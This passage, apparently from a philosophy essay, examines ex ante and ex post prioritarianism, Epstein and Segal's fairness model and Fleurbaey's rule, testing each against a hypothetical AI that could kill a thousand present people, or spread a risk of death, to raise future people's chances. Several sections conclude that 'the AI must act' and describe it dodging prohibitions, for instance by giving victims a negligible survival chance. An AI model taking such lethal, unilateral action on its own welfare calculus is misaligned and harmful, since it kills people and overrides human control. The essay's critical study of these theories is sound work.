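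Adler and Sanchirico describe a planner who decides afresh after each coin toss. She has 100 units of well-being to give to whichever of two people wins, and each further toss uses up one unit. She measures welfare as the two people's total expected well-being minus half the gap between their expected levels. If she stops after the first toss, the winner has 100 and the loser nothing, which scores 50. Another toss would give each an expected 49.5 and score 99. They calculate that she goes on tossing until only two units are left, and they regard this as a strong reason to judge society's choices ex post.

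Epstein and Segal's planner escapes this absurdity, but only by letting things that can no longer happen affect what she does now. Another of their examples shows how strong this effect can be. A society of two people has one unit of health, worth 10 to whoever gets it, and two units of money. One unit of money is worth 2 to a person, and both together are worth 3. Welfare is the product of the two people's expected utilities. The best plan is to toss a coin for the health and give each person one unit of money, so that each expects 7 and welfare is 49.

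Once the first person has won the health, splitting the money evenly leaves the two people at 12 and 2, for a product of 24. Giving all the money to the loser would leave them at 10 and 3, for a product of 30. A planner starting afresh would therefore break the plan to help the loser. A planner who respects the original lottery keeps to it, because breaking it only in this case would have given the two people expected utilities of 6 and 7.5, for a product of 45, compared with 49 under the original plan. Having had a fair chance weakens the loser's claim to help afterwards. That seems acceptable when the prize is a treat, but it is more worrying when the loser will die.

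### Do people share chances or outcomes?

Economists have tested these ideas with *dictator games*, in which one participant decides how much of a sum of money to give to another, who has no say. *Dictating Risk* (Brock, Lange and Ozbay, 2013) compared the standard game with several risky versions. In some of these, the recipient got a chance of winning a prize instead of a sure payment, and the chance depended on how much the dictator gave up. Dictators gave up an average of 21% of their money in the standard game, but 15% when the recipient got only a chance.

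A risk-neutral dictator who compares only expected payoffs should not respond to this change. Yet participants who gave more in the standard game were also more likely to equalise chances in the risky games, so they did not ignore chances either. Brock and colleagues conclude that neither purely ex ante nor purely ex post comparisons can explain the participants' behaviour, and the August 2012 version of their paper suggests a combination of the two.

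The evidence against a purely ex ante explanation is weaker than this suggests. Krawczyk and Le Lec (2016), in a comment also called *Dictating the Risk*, object that results did not differ significantly between the most relevant versions of the game, and that the argument assumes participants are risk-neutral. Without that assumption, someone who compares prospects might still give less because she thinks a chance is worth less to the recipient than its expected value. Beaud, Lefebvre and Rosaz (2023), in *Other-Regarding Preferences and Giving Decision in a Risky Environment*, also assume risk neutrality when they derive that a purely ex post dictator should generally give a different amount if the recipient's payoff is risky. Experiments with small sums of money are weak evidence about lethal risks, but the results do suggest that Diamond's preference is not unique to philosophers.

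### A lottery for the victims

Suppose that in the known-victims version the AI draws exactly 1,000 people by lot from the 8 billion alive. Diamond's reasoning favours this lottery over naming the thousand in advance, because nobody has a weaker claim to live than anyone else. But it does not distinguish the lottery from the independent-risk and shared-risk versions, because each present person has the same prospect in all three.

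The randomization axiom doesn't settle whether the AI may kill anyone, because it applies only when the options are equally good overall, as two different lists of a thousand victims are. Acting and doing nothing aren't equally good on any view of the test case, and doing nothing already gives all present people the same chance of being killed by the AI, which is zero. Epstein and Segal recall the trial of a seaman named Holmes, who helped to throw passengers out of an overloaded longboat after a shipwreck in 1841. The judge said that the victims should have been chosen by lot, partly to prevent "partiality and oppression". He was discussing how to choose victims when a boat was carrying too many people, whereas the present people in the test case are in no danger until the AI acts.

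Epstein and Segal's function gives the same answer as Harsanyi's sum here. With λ at 0, which gives equal prospects the most weight, the lottery scores 3.6 million higher than naming the victims, but acting at all raises the score by about 3.6 × 10^27. The penalty for unequal prospects almost vanishes in such a large population. Epstein and Segal anticipate this, saying that λ should probably depend on population size. They also allow functions that weight people unequally, which could protect present people, but the axioms about fair chances give no reason to choose those weights.

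Treating chances as goods doesn't change the verdict either. Suppose a chance is worth the square root of its probability, so that a half chance of a good life is worth about 71% of a good life. A small drop in a near-certain chance of survival then counts for only half as much as usual. Present people lose about 30,000 units under the lottery and 60,000 if the victims are named, while future people gain about 42 billion.

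A more radical way to give everyone a fair chance would be to randomise the decision itself. In *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis*, Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey (2024) defend a model that can work by choosing one person at random and doing what that person prefers. In Diamond's example, the model recommends tossing the coin, as he wanted. Suppose the AI drew from everyone in the test case, present and future, and each person wanted what was best for themselves. It would draw a present person about 8 times in a million, and in the independent-risk and shared-risk versions it would hold back only when it did. In the known-victims version, only the thousand have anything to lose, and the chance of drawing one of them is about one in a trillion, so the people with the most at stake would have almost no influence on the decision.

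Epstein and Segal's answer to the problem of Machina's mother, which is to respect the lottery's result, makes things worse for whoever loses. Once the AI has drawn the thousand names, it again faces a choice with known victims. If it judges that choice without regard to the lottery, it will find killing them unfair and prefer to draw again. If it respects the lottery, it will kill them on the grounds that they have already had their chance.

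Epstein and Segal's model does protect healthy people in one case. If transplants were free of risk and cost, society could respond to each organ failure by choosing someone at random and forcing them to swap organs with the patient. A utilitarian would be indifferent, since one person ends up with the failed organ either way. Epstein and Segal reject the swap because a natural lottery has already decided whose organ fails, and the patient no longer has an equal claim to a healthy one. This breaks ties between policies that leave the same number of people healthy, but their axioms do not forbid taking the organ if that would save enough additional people.

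A concern for equal prospects can even count in favour of the act. Present people begin with an expected well-being of 60 and future people with 30. When the AI spreads the risk over everyone alive, it slightly lowers present people's expected well-being and raises future people's, so their prospects become a little more equal.

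## Does giving priority to people with poor prospects protect present people?

Epstein and Segal's function rewards equality between people's prospects. *Prioritarianism*, also called the priority view, is simpler. It holds that a benefit counts for more the worse off its recipient is, regardless of how others are doing. *Ex ante prioritarianism* applies this to prospects, so a benefit counts for more the lower the recipient's expected well-being is. People whom the AI is certain to kill have very poor prospects, so this view looks like a promising way to protect the thousand named people in the test case.

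### The formula and the reasons for it

Gustafsson (2021), in *Ex-Ante Prioritarianism Violates Sequential Ex-Ante Pareto*, gives the value of an act as

V = Σᵢ f(Σₛ pₛvᵢ(s))

where vᵢ(s) is person i's well-being in state s and pₛ is the probability of that state. The inner sum is the person's expected well-being, and f converts it into a measure of how much it matters morally. The function f has to be increasing, so that a better prospect always adds something, and concave, meaning that its curve flattens as it rises and each further unit adds less. Ex post prioritarianism uses the same f but applies it to people's levels in each outcome before averaging.

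The square root is one such function, and the ex ante calculation for Ann and Ben in the first section used it. It also supports Diamond's coin toss, because two half chances of the medicine score √0.5 + √0.5, about 1.41, while giving Ann the dose outright scores 1.

The case for priority doesn't depend on risk. In *Another Defence of the Priority View*, Parfit (2012) imagines that we can raise Tom's well-being from 10 to 20 or Ted's from 80 to 91. Ted would gain slightly more, but Parfit thinks that most people who aren't utilitarians would help Tom. If we value well-being by its square root, Tom's gain counts for 1.31 and Ted's for 0.60. An egalitarian would also help Tom, because this narrows the gap between them. Parfit's reason is that Tom's well-being is low, which would be just as strong a reason if Ted did not exist. He compares this to mountaineers, who find it harder to breathe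 the higher they climb, whether or not anyone is below them. A prioritarian therefore needn't accept that if some people are partly blind, it would be in one way better for everyone to go completely blind.

If a person's expected well-being measures how good a prospect is for her, no prioritarian rule can respect both ex ante Pareto and *state dominance*, the principle that an option is better if its result is better in every state. Suppose a coin toss will leave Ann at 80 and Ben at 20, or the other way round, and the alternative is 50 each for certain. Both people expect 50 under either option, so by ex ante Pareto the options are equally good. But prioritarians think 50 each is better than either result of the coin toss, so by state dominance the certain option is better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) uses an example like this one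 to show the conflict.

The main attraction of ex ante prioritarianism is that it satisfies ex ante Pareto. Raising everyone's expected well-being always raises the sum it uses to rank options, so it never favours an option that gives everyone a worse prospect, whereas the ex post form sometimes does. However, it violates state dominance, which Alexandrie (2023), in *Must Prioritarians be Antiegalitarian?*, describes as a much weaker requirement than expected utility theory.

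### Is a risk within one life like a conflict between two people?

An influential objection to the priority view is another reason to prefer its ex ante form. Otsuka and Voorhoeve (2009), in *Why it matters that some are worse off than others*, argue that prioritarians treat a gamble within one person's life like a conflict between different people. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates the objection with Anandi, who will develop either a severe or a slight impairment, with equal probability, and must be treated before anyone knows which.

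| Treatment | If severe | If slight | Expected well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| For the severe impairment | 4 | 7 | 5.5 |
| For the slight impairment | 2 | 10 | 6 |

The second treatment gives Anandi the better prospect, and nobody else is involved. If she turns out to have the severe impairment, her doctor can tell her that the choice was in her interests when he made it. Someone who takes square roots in each outcome first will choose the other treatment, which scores 2.32 against 2.29. That seems to give her possible worse-off self a claim against her possible better-off self, as if they were two people.

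Now suppose that Bernard certainly has the severe impairment and Chimwala the slight one. Treatment could raise either Bernard from 2 to 4 or Chimwala from 7 to 10. Chimwala's larger gain can't compensate Bernard, because it isn't his. Otsuka and Voorhoeve think this *separateness of persons* gives Bernard a kind of claim that is absent in Anandi's case. They argue that if a possible gain only just outweighs a possible loss within one life, the same gain to one person should not outweigh the same loss to another who is worse off.

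Ex ante prioritarians can accept much of this. They maximise Anandi's expected well-being, since f always rises with it. When f is the square root, they treat Bernard rather than Chimwala, because Bernard's gain counts for 0.59 and Chimwala's for 0.52. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the objection about Anandi applies only to the ex post form.

But they disagree with Otsuka about a case that combines the two. Suppose two people each have an even chance of either impairment, and one will have the severe impairment and the other the slight one. Each has the same prospect as Anandi, so ex ante prioritarianism favours treating the slight impairment in both. Otsuka would treat the severe one, because somebody is certain to have it and to be worse off than the other.

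Parfit replies to Otsuka and Voorhoeve with a case of this kind. Suppose Tom has an even chance of being at 10 or at 80, and we must decide, without being able to ask him, whether to give him 10 units if he is badly off or 11 if he is well off. Parfit would choose the 10 units, although this gives Tom a slightly lower expected benefit. Now suppose there is also Ted, whose luck will be the opposite of Tom's. Otsuka and Voorhoeve agree that we should then help whoever is badly off. But adding Ted changes nothing for Tom. If we had aimed for the larger benefit and Tom turned out to be at 10, he could make the same complaint with or without Ted. If his higher expected benefit answers that complaint in one case, it also answers it in the other.

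Otsuka could reply that when Ted is present, we are certain to help someone who is badly off, while with Tom alone we have only an even chance of doing so. Parfit finds it hard to see why that should matter. If saving ten lives is better than saving five, then an even chance of saving ten is better than an even chance of saving five.

Parfit also denies that this would make prioritarians override people's own choices. In one of his cases, a patient named Dick faces a choice between treatments much like Anandi's. If Dick is conscious and prefers the treatment with the higher expected benefit, his doctors can respect his choice. If he is unconscious, they may reasonably be more cautious on his behalf than he would have to be when choosing for himself.

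Parfit tests the priority view in a case with no inequality. In one world, fifteen people each suffer a hundred years of agony. In another, a billion people each suffer one minute of agony, which is slightly more in total. Parfit thinks the first world is clearly worse. Prioritarians can explain this by how badly off each of the fifteen is, but egalitarians can't, because everyone within each world is equally badly off.

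These replies are a good defence of giving priority to the worse off, but an ex ante prioritarian can't use all of them. Parfit rejects the idea that lowering everyone's expected well-being must be wrong, and that idea is the main reason for adopting the ex ante form. When Tom and Ted have opposite luck, an ex ante prioritarian will raise whoever is at 80 to 91 and leave the other at 10. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Parfit's response to the objection was a hybrid principle that includes both forms.

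Thomas Porter's *In Defence of the Priority View* (2012) disputes the appeal to separateness, arguing that prioritarianism is a plausible response to the separateness of persons and that at most it ignores the unity of each individual. This seems right about the ex post form. The ex ante form respects the unity of a life by allowing gains and losses within it to cancel out. It gives more weight to people with poor prospects, but it still adds up the weighted gains and losses across people, so enough small gains to others can outweigh someone's whole life.

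### The square root applied to the test case

If the AI does nothing, each present person has an expected well-being of 60 and each future person 30. Killing a named person lowers that person's priority-weighted value from √60, about 7.75, to 0. If the AI instead spreads the same expected deaths over everyone, each person's expected well-being falls very slightly below 60, and each unit lost subtracts about 1/(2√60), or 0.065, from the weighted total. Future people start at 30, so each unit they gain adds about 0.091.

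| | Total expected well-being | With square roots |
|---|---|---|
| Loss to a thousand named people | 60,000 | 7,746 |
| Loss when everyone shares the risk | 60,000 | 3,873 |
| Gain to future people | 60 billion | 5.48 billion |

The named victims count double because they lose all their units, including the first and most important ones. Spreading the risk takes only each person's last and least important unit. The independent-risk and shared-risk versions again give the same result.

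The AI must act in all three versions. Taking the square root lowers the ratio of gain to loss in the known-victims version from the utilitarian figure of a million to about 707,000. In the two versions that spread the risk, it raises the ratio to about 1.4 million, because present people start with the better prospects. The earlier calculation that treated chances as goods gave the same ratios, because everyone's prospect here is some chance of a good life.

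The difference is clearer with more victims. For the same future gain, a utilitarian AI would kill up to a billion people, whether or not they are named. With the square root, the limit is about 707 million if the victims are named. If everyone alive shares the risk equally, the limit rises to about 1.35 billion expected deaths, or roughly a one in six chance of death each. Priority for poor prospects therefore protects people who know they will die somewhat more than utilitarianism does, but it protects people who face a moderate risk of death less.

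### Could a different function protect present people?

In the versions that spread the risk, present people can't be protected by replacing the square root with a more sharply curved function, as a prioritarian might want to do. Present people lose a total of 60,000 expected units at a level of about 60, and future people gain 60 billion at a level of about 30. For any concave f, a unit at 30 matters at least as much as a unit at 60, so the weighted gain is at least a million times the weighted loss, and a more sharply curved function strengthens the case for acting.

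Future people's prospects would have to be much better than ours to change this result. To rule out the spread risk while keeping the square root, their expected well-being would have to be about 60 trillion, a trillion times that of a good life now.

In the known-victims version, a sharp enough curve can reverse the verdict. The thousand people lose everything between 60 and 0, so f must give enormous weight to the units at the bottom. On average, a unit between 0 and 30 has to count about two million times as much as a unit at 30. One function that does this makes each unit count 44% less than the one below it:

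f(w) = −e^(−0.58w)

The loss to the named victims is then 1,000 on this scale, and the gain to future people is about 966, so the AI does not act. But anyone who adopts this function must use it in every other case too, and it implies that giving one unit to one person at 0 is better than raising 15 million people from 30 to 60.

The most extreme view gives absolute priority to whoever has the worst prospect, which is Rawls's maximin principle applied to prospects. This view forbids killing the named people, because nobody else has a prospect as bad as certain death. But it requires the AI to impose the risk in the other two versions, because the people with the worst prospects there are future people, at 30, and the act improves their chances.

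The logarithm gives absolute protection only against reducing someone's expected well-being to exactly 0. Since log 0 is minus infinity, that reduction is an infinite loss, which no finite gain can justify. An AI could escape this prohibition by giving its victims a negligible chance of survival. Suppose each of the thousand has a one-in-a-million chance of surviving and going on to have a good life. Each person's expected well-being is then 0.00006, and the total loss is about 13,800 on the logarithmic scale, far less than the gain of 2 billion.

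A related problem arises for any f, because ex ante prioritarianism averages a person's possible outcomes before applying f. A commenter on the forum post *Ex ante prioritarianism and negative-leaning utilitarianism do not override individual interests* imagines someone who is almost certain to be born with a painful disease, grow up poor, be tortured for years and die at 25. She also has a minuscule chance of an astronomically good life, so her expected well-being is enormous. An ex ante prioritarian would therefore give very little weight to preventing her suffering, even if it cost only a cent. The post's author agreed that this was too harsh, and thought it would be even if her chance of the amazing life were 10%.

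### People who may never exist

In the variant of the test case, the 10^15 future people exist only if the act succeeds. To apply the formula, we need an expected well-being for people who will probably never live. Gustafsson mentions two proposals by Voorhoeve and the economist Marc Fleurbaey. One counts non-existence as a well-being of 0. The other uses each person's expected well-being given that she exists.

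If non-existence counts as 0, the act raises each possible person's expected well-being from 0 to 0.00006. The square root of 0.00006 is about 0.0077, and multiplying by the 10^15 possible people gives a gain of about 7.7 × 10^12. Total expected well-being is still 60 billion, but with square roots the gain is about 1,400 times larger than in the main case and a billion times the named victims' loss. Merely possible people get nearly the highest priority, because only those whom the AI is certain to kill have worse prospects.

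Much of this increase arises because the square root is infinitely steep at 0. With log(1 + w), which is less steep there, the gain is only about 15 million times the loss to the named victims, but that is still more than enough to require the act.

Counting non-existence as 0 has another strange effect. So far we have assumed that 10^15 particular people might exist. But who is born depends on accidents, such as which sperm reaches which egg. Suppose that for each of the 10^15 places in the future population there are a million possible people, all equally likely to fill it. Each person then has a millionth of the previous chance of existing, which divides the square root by only a thousand. Since there are a million times as many possible people, the total gain becomes a thousand times larger, even though the same number of people would live and their lives would be just as good.

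Gustafsson doubts that anyone can have a level of well-being without having a life. If he is right, a possible person who never exists could not be owed priority.

The second proposal avoids the multiplication of possible people. The forum post's version counts only the people who exist in a given outcome, applies f to each person's expected well-being conditional on existing, and then averages over the possible populations. In the variant, everyone who might exist would have a good life, so each counts as √60. With a one-in-a-million chance that 10^15 of them exist, the expected gain is about 7.7 billion, however many different people might have filled each place. That is a million times the named victims' loss and two million times the loss when everyone shares the risk.

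So the AI acts on either proposal. Some prioritarians would add a *critical level*, so that a new life improves things only if its well-being exceeds some threshold. The gain in the second proposal would then depend on how far a good life exceeds that threshold. The threshold would have to be almost exactly 60 to save the named victims, and creating a person with a good life would then add practically nothing.

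Parfit, by contrast, says that the priority view can't be applied when different people would exist in the different possible outcomes, and that such cases need other principles. On that view, ex ante prioritarianism doesn't apply to the variant. One could also restrict the formula to people who will exist whatever the AI does. In the variant, the restricted formula forbids the act, but only because it leaves out everyone who could gain, and a utilitarian sum with the same restriction would forbid it too. In the main case, the restriction makes no difference because the future people will exist anyway.

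### A sequence that leaves everyone with a worse prospect

The main advantage of the ex ante form is supposed to be that it avoids choices that worsen everyone's prospects. Gustafsson argues that it does this only for single choices, and that following it through a sequence of choices can still leave everyone worse off in expectation.

Here is his example, with numbers suited to the square root. A fair coin is tossed, and someone who knows the result then chooses how well off two people, Alice and Bob, will be.

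| Result of the toss | Equal option | Unequal option |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | Alice 50, Bob 50 | Alice 81, Bob 25 |
| Tails | Alice 50, Bob 50 | Alice 25, Bob 81 |

1. After heads, no uncertainty remains, so each person's expected well-being is simply what she or he will get. The equal option scores √50 + √50, about 14.14. The unequal one scores 9 + 5 = 14. The ex ante prioritarian chooses the equal option.
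2. After tails, the scores are the same and so is the choice.
3. Before the toss, then, Alice and Bob can each expect 50.
4. If the plan had been to take the unequal option both times, each would have had an even chance of 81 or 25, with an expected well-being of 53.

Both people would have had a better prospect under the other plan. The numbers are only an illustration, but Gustafsson shows that a similar example exists for every increasing, concave f. The problem arises even for an ex ante prioritarian who foresees her later choices. If she could choose a whole plan before the toss, she would prefer the unequal one, by 14.56 to 14.14, but she would know that she would abandon it once the coin had landed.

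She might reply that the unequal plan was never available, because she can't make her later self carry it out. Gustafsson answers that the only obstacle is her own moral theory, and that we can't excuse a theory's results on the grounds that its followers will act on it. She might say instead that people can't intend to do what they know they won't do. Gustafsson thinks that forming such an intention may be irrational but is possible.

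A more substantial reply is to be *resolute*, which means choosing the best plan at the outset and sticking to it. This resembles Epstein and Segal's answer to the problem of Machina's mother, and it gives Alice and Bob 53 each in expectation. But it needs a starting point from which to measure everyone's expectations, and Gustafsson finds no satisfactory one. Starting before the toss is arbitrary, since we chose to begin the story there. If each agent starts from her own first choice, the problem returns when one person chooses after heads and another after tails. If everyone starts from the beginning of time, we need prospects for people who at that point might never have existed, and the difficulty about merely possible people returns.

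After heads, a resolute prioritarian must choose the unequal option even though she knows that it leaves Bob with 25 instead of 50 so that Alice can have 81 instead of 50. This also seems contrary to her own view, since giving priority to the worse off was meant to rule out such choices. She can say that Bob had a fair chance, but the toss is over, and Gustafsson sees no reason why prospects that people no longer have should still count.

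She could avoid having to choose again by binding herself in advance, but she has no way to do so in the example. She could also claim that adopting a plan changes the value of the outcomes, so that following the plan becomes best. Gustafsson finds this implausible, because whether Bob's 25 is a bad result shouldn't depend on what someone had planned.

The remaining option is to accept the result. An ex ante prioritarian can say that she is concerned with people's prospects at the time she acts. Alice and Bob disagree at that point, so there is no unanimity for her to override. This position is consistent, but it is less attractive than the original one because, at the beginning, both Alice and Bob would want her to follow some other theory. Gustafsson thinks that both versions have much the same fault, so the standard argument for preferring the ex ante version fails. He does not conclude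 that the ex post version is better.

The same conflict can arise in the test case if the stakes are lower. Suppose the act raises future people's chance of good lives by one in a trillion instead of one in a million. With square roots, their gain is about 5,480 units, which is more than the 3,873 that present people lose when they share the risk but less than the 7,746 that a thousand named people lose. If the AI plans to choose its thousand victims by lot, killing them looks worthwhile before the draw but not once it has their names. A resolute AI would kill them anyway. An AI that wasn't resolute would spare them, but before the draw it would have a reason to set up the lottery so that the losers die automatically.

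## Does judging the final distribution protect present people better?

An AI that judged only how people end up would not change its mind about killing a thousand people once it had drawn their names, since a thousand people die whoever they are. *Ex post prioritarianism* works this way. It uses the same f as the ex ante form, but applies it to people's levels in each state before averaging:

V = Σₛ pₛ Σᵢ f(vᵢ(s))

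Adler, Bossert and colleagues (2025), in *Ex post approaches to prioritarianism and sufficientarianism*, prove that for a fixed population only rules of this form meet five conditions. Society must rank acts by the expected value of some measure of outcomes, and it must ignore the levels of anyone the choice does not affect. When there is no risk, it must count it as an improvement when one person gains and nobody loses, and also when a transfer goes from someone better off to someone worse off without reversing their positions. The fifth, a technical condition, rules out sudden jumps.

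In the test case, this rule protects present people no better than a plain sum does. The AI causes 1,000 expected deaths in every version, and each death takes someone from 60 to 0. It also raises an expected billion future people from 0 to 60. With square roots, each change counts for √60, about 7.75. The loss is 7,746 and the gain is 7.75 billion, a million times as much, so the rule requires the AI to act in all three versions. The gain is the same in the variant where the future people exist only if the act succeeds, provided a life that never happens adds nothing.

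Under ex post prioritarianism, a more sharply curved f makes no difference, because a victim's loss and a future person's gain both equal f(60) − f(0). A future person with a neutral life counts as exactly as badly off as someone who has died. Under ex ante prioritarianism, a more sharply curved f could at least protect the named victims.

The curve matters again if the future people will have tolerable lives anyway. Suppose they end up at either 30 or 60. With the function −e^(−0.58w) from the last section, the expected gain is about 28 and the loss is still 1,000, so the AI must hold back in all three versions. Ex ante prioritarianism would still require the AI to impose the spread risk, because future people would still have the worse prospects.

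### A sure 30 or an even chance of 100

Suppose everyone can have 30 for certain, or a fair coin toss can give everyone 100 or everyone 0. Each person's expected outcome from the toss is 50, so the toss is better by ex ante Pareto. Ex post prioritarianism that takes the square root of each person's outcome favours the sure option, which scores 5.48 per person against an expected 5 for the toss.

In Ann and Ben's case, the evaluator could say she overrode their shared preference because one of them would end up far behind the other. She can't give that reason here, because everyone ends up equal whatever happens. Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, calls this violation of Pareto "extreme and hard to justify". The scale of well-being already reflects any caution that is in people's own interests, and the square root adds more.

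Parfit would not accept that equality settles the matter. On his view, priority doesn't depend on comparisons with other people, so the units between 0 and 30 deserve extra weight even if everyone gains or loses them together. But the evaluator would still have to tell a whole population that she had refused a gamble that was in each person's interests, and that nobody else stood to benefit from her refusal.

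### Deciding as one would with full information

The case for overriding ex ante Pareto is stronger when someone is certain to lose. In *Decide as You Would with Full Information!* (2012), Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve imagine two boys, Adam and Bill, who will go blind unless a stranger, Teresa, gives them one of two medicines. Full sight is worth 1.

| Medicine | Boy | State 1 | State 2 | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
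| Equal | Adam | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Equal | Bill | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Unequal | Adam | 1 | 0.65 | 0.825 |
| Unequal | Bill | 0.65 | 1 | 0.825 |

Both boys have a better prospect with the unequal medicine. But Teresa cares about the worse off, and she would choose the equal medicine if she knew which boy would be left at 0.65, whether it was Adam or Bill. She therefore already knows what she would choose with full information, and Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve argue that she should choose it now. Their principle is a form of state dominance.

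A defender of ex ante Pareto can justify Teresa's choice to each boy by saying that she weighed his possible gain against his possible loss just as a guardian concerned only with him would have, and did the best she could for him with the information she had.

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve reply that the approval of an ignorant guardian counts for little. Suppose Teresa knows that the unequal medicine will favour Adam, but Bill's guardian does not. She can't justify that medicine to Bill by pointing out that his guardian agreed to it. The same is true if she didn't know but could have found out for free and chose not to. She should want the approval of fully informed guardians, and although she can't consult them, she knows that they would disagree.

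This reply is less decisive than it looks, because in both examples Teresa either has the missing information or could get it. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve also accept that when only Adam's interests are at stake, Teresa may reasonably do what is best for him in expectation, although his guardian is just as ignorant. Ignorance alone therefore does not discredit a prospect, and the argument depends on the dominance principle. That principle seems hard to reject in this case, because Teresa would learn only which boy loses, and her answer is the same for either.

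A utilitarian can resist this argument by saying that Teresa should choose the unequal medicine even with full information, because it gives a total of 1.65 in each state, while the equal one gives 1.6. Anyone who agrees with Teresa about the cases without uncertainty will find it much harder to keep ex ante Pareto.

Another possible defence is that if Adam and Bill were adults and both asked for the unequal medicine, refusing them might seem to disrespect their autonomy. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve answer that autonomy covers only choices that people have a right to make, and that the medicine belongs to Teresa. They allow that a doctor acting as a patient's agent may have to follow the patient's expected interests. Public officials have wider duties. In 2009 a US task force recommended against routine mammograms for women in their forties because, for each woman, the expected harms slightly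 outweighed the expected benefits. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve think officials making such decisions should also consider the women who would otherwise die early.

Ex ante Pareto might not favour the unequal medicine. "Adam" and "Bill" each expect more from it, but "whichever boy ends up with worse sight" gets 0.65 instead of 0.8. *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* argues that the principle is not fully defined and that a "supervaluationist" way of completing it is preferable. In the usual sense of that word, the principle would recommend an option only if it were better on every acceptable reading. If descriptions like "whichever boy ends up with worse sight" are acceptable, the principle does not recommend the unequal medicine.

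The full-information argument doesn't settle whether to choose the toss that gives everyone either 100 or 0, since someone with full information would choose the toss in one state and the sure 30 in the other. It doesn't settle the test case either. In the known-victims version, a fully informed AI would almost always learn that the act makes no difference to the future, and would spare the thousand. But there is a one-in-a-million chance it would learn that 10^15 good lives depend on the act, and a prioritarian AI would then go ahead.

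### The equally-distributed equivalent

Fleurbaey wants a rule that chooses the equal medicine for Adam and Bill but respects everyone's prospects when all share the same fate. He uses the *equally-distributed equivalent* of an outcome, which is the level that would be just as good if everyone had it. For n people it is

e = f⁻¹((f(v₁) + … + f(vₙ)) / n).

With the square root, the equal amount for each person that would be as good as the outcome is the square of the average square root. If Ann has 9 and Ben has 81, the average of 3 and 9 is 6, so the outcome is as good as 36 each. Fleurbaey's rule takes this equal amount for each outcome and averages it over the states, so the toss between 100 and 0 for everyone scores 50 and beats the sure 30.

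He derives the rule from state dominance, the Pareto principle for cases without risk, and ex ante Pareto restricted to cases where everyone ends up equally well off.

1. Replace the distribution in each state with the equal distribution that is just as good. By dominance, this leaves the value of the act unchanged.
2. Everyone now faces the same risk, so everyone has the same expected level.
3. By the restricted Pareto principle, the act with the higher expected level is better.

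To show why dominance matters, Fleurbaey describes a climatic change that will either help the far north and south at the expense of the tropics or do the reverse. Both results are much worse than no change, but nobody's expected well-being falls. Someone who compares only people's prospects must call the change harmless, even though she knows she will call it a disaster once it has happened.

### Is it better if people live or die together?

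Suppose two people each have an equal chance of ending up with 1 or 0, where 0 means death. Their individual prospects don't determine whether they will live or die together.

| Risk | Possible results | Ex post prioritarianism | Expected equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | both get 1 or both get 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Independent | both, one or neither gets 1 | 1 | 0.375 |
| Exactly one survives | one gets 1, the other 0 | 1 | 0.25 |

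Both scores use the square root. Ex post prioritarianism ranks the three risks equally because it adds up each person's results separately. Fleurbaey's rule favours the shared risk, which never leaves one person better off than the other. Fleurbaey finds it especially intuitive that a hazard certain to kill someone is worse than one that may well kill nobody.

Many people have the opposite reaction when the numbers are large, and would rather lose a few people for certain than risk losing everyone. Squaring the number of deaths is one way to express this aversion to catastrophe. The expected square is 2 for the shared risk, 1.5 for independent risks and 1 when exactly one person dies. Fleurbaey cites Ralph Keeney's 1980 point that avoiding catastrophes means concentrating risk on particular people. For example, if two people face independent half chances of death, there is a one in four chance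 of losing both, and choosing one of them to die removes that chance.

The two attitudes rank the versions of the test case in opposite orders. The expected square of the number of deaths is 1 million in the known-victims version, 1.001 million in the independent-risk version and 8 trillion in the shared-risk version. Someone averse to catastrophe would therefore rather kill a thousand named people than spread the risk. Someone averse to inequality among present people would prefer the shared risk. Fleurbaey's rule with the square root, applied to present people alone, counts a thousand certain deaths as twice as bad as a one in 8 million chance that everyone dies.

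Fleurbaey thinks catastrophes seem especially bad only because we imagine the death of one generation puts the next at risk. The test case excludes that risk. Some people may still think it worse to lose everyone at once, perhaps because every community and tradition would end too, but that would be a loss beyond the well-being levels in the case.

Once future people are included, the difference between the versions nearly disappears. Present people are only 8 in every million of the population, so the shared risk is better than the known deaths by only about 8 parts in a million under Fleurbaey's rule with the square root. In all three versions the gain is about a million times the loss, so the AI must act.

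### Stronger aversion to inequality

Fleurbaey's rule can protect some present people if it uses a sharper curve. The extreme case is *ex post leximin*, which ranks options by the expected level of whoever is worst off in each outcome and breaks ties by the second-worst position, then the third, and so on. If the AI does nothing, the worst-off person's level is equally likely to be 60 or 0, so the expected level is 30. In the known-victims version somebody is certain to be at 0, and in the independent-risk version this is almost certain, so leximin forbids both. But it requires taking the shared risk, because that raises the worst-off person's expected level slightly, to about 30.00006.

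A less extreme rule gives the same verdicts. With f(w) = −e^(−0.58w), a thousand deaths in an otherwise happy population of 10^15 reduce the equally-distributed equivalent from 60 to about 48. The expected equivalent falls from 30 to about 24, whereas improving the future people's chance adds only 0.00006. Ex post prioritarianism with the same f still requires the sacrifice. Both views give weight to people who end up badly off, but under Fleurbaey's rule a few deaths among many good lives are far worse than the same deaths when most people are at 0.

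This protection therefore depends on how well other people's lives go, including those of people who are already dead. Suppose we include past people, and a billion of them had neutral lives. The happiest possible outcome then already contains a billion people at 0, so another thousand at 0 make little difference. The expected gain becomes about 28 times the loss, and the AI must kill the thousand. It seems absurd that their lives should depend on how well people lived centuries ago.

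Adler and colleagues also object to letting unaffected people's levels influence a choice. They argue that discovering Cleopatra had been miserable should not change public policy today. Ex post prioritarianism avoids the problem by treating each person's level separately, but it breaks ex ante Pareto even when everyone shares the same fate. Adler and colleagues prove that this choice is unavoidable, because no complete and consistent ranking can at once ignore unaffected people, treat equal risks with the same expected level as equally good, and always prefer to share a given total equally.

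Fleurbaey himself found that his rule can make the verdict on one person's gamble depend on the well-being of someone it doesn't affect. Suppose Ann can keep a level of 2 or take an even chance of 4.5 or 0, while Ben is unaffected. With square roots, the rule rejects the gamble if Ben is at 2, because the gamble scores 1.81 and the sure option scores 2. It accepts the gamble if Ben is at 0, because the scores are then 0.56 and 0.5. One might instead require that a group be allowed to take a risk they all share whenever each of them expects to gain and nobody else is affected. Fleurbaey proves that this requirement, together with dominance, leads back to a weighted sum of everyone's expected well-being, and he calls this a "quite serious challenge" to inequality aversion in general.

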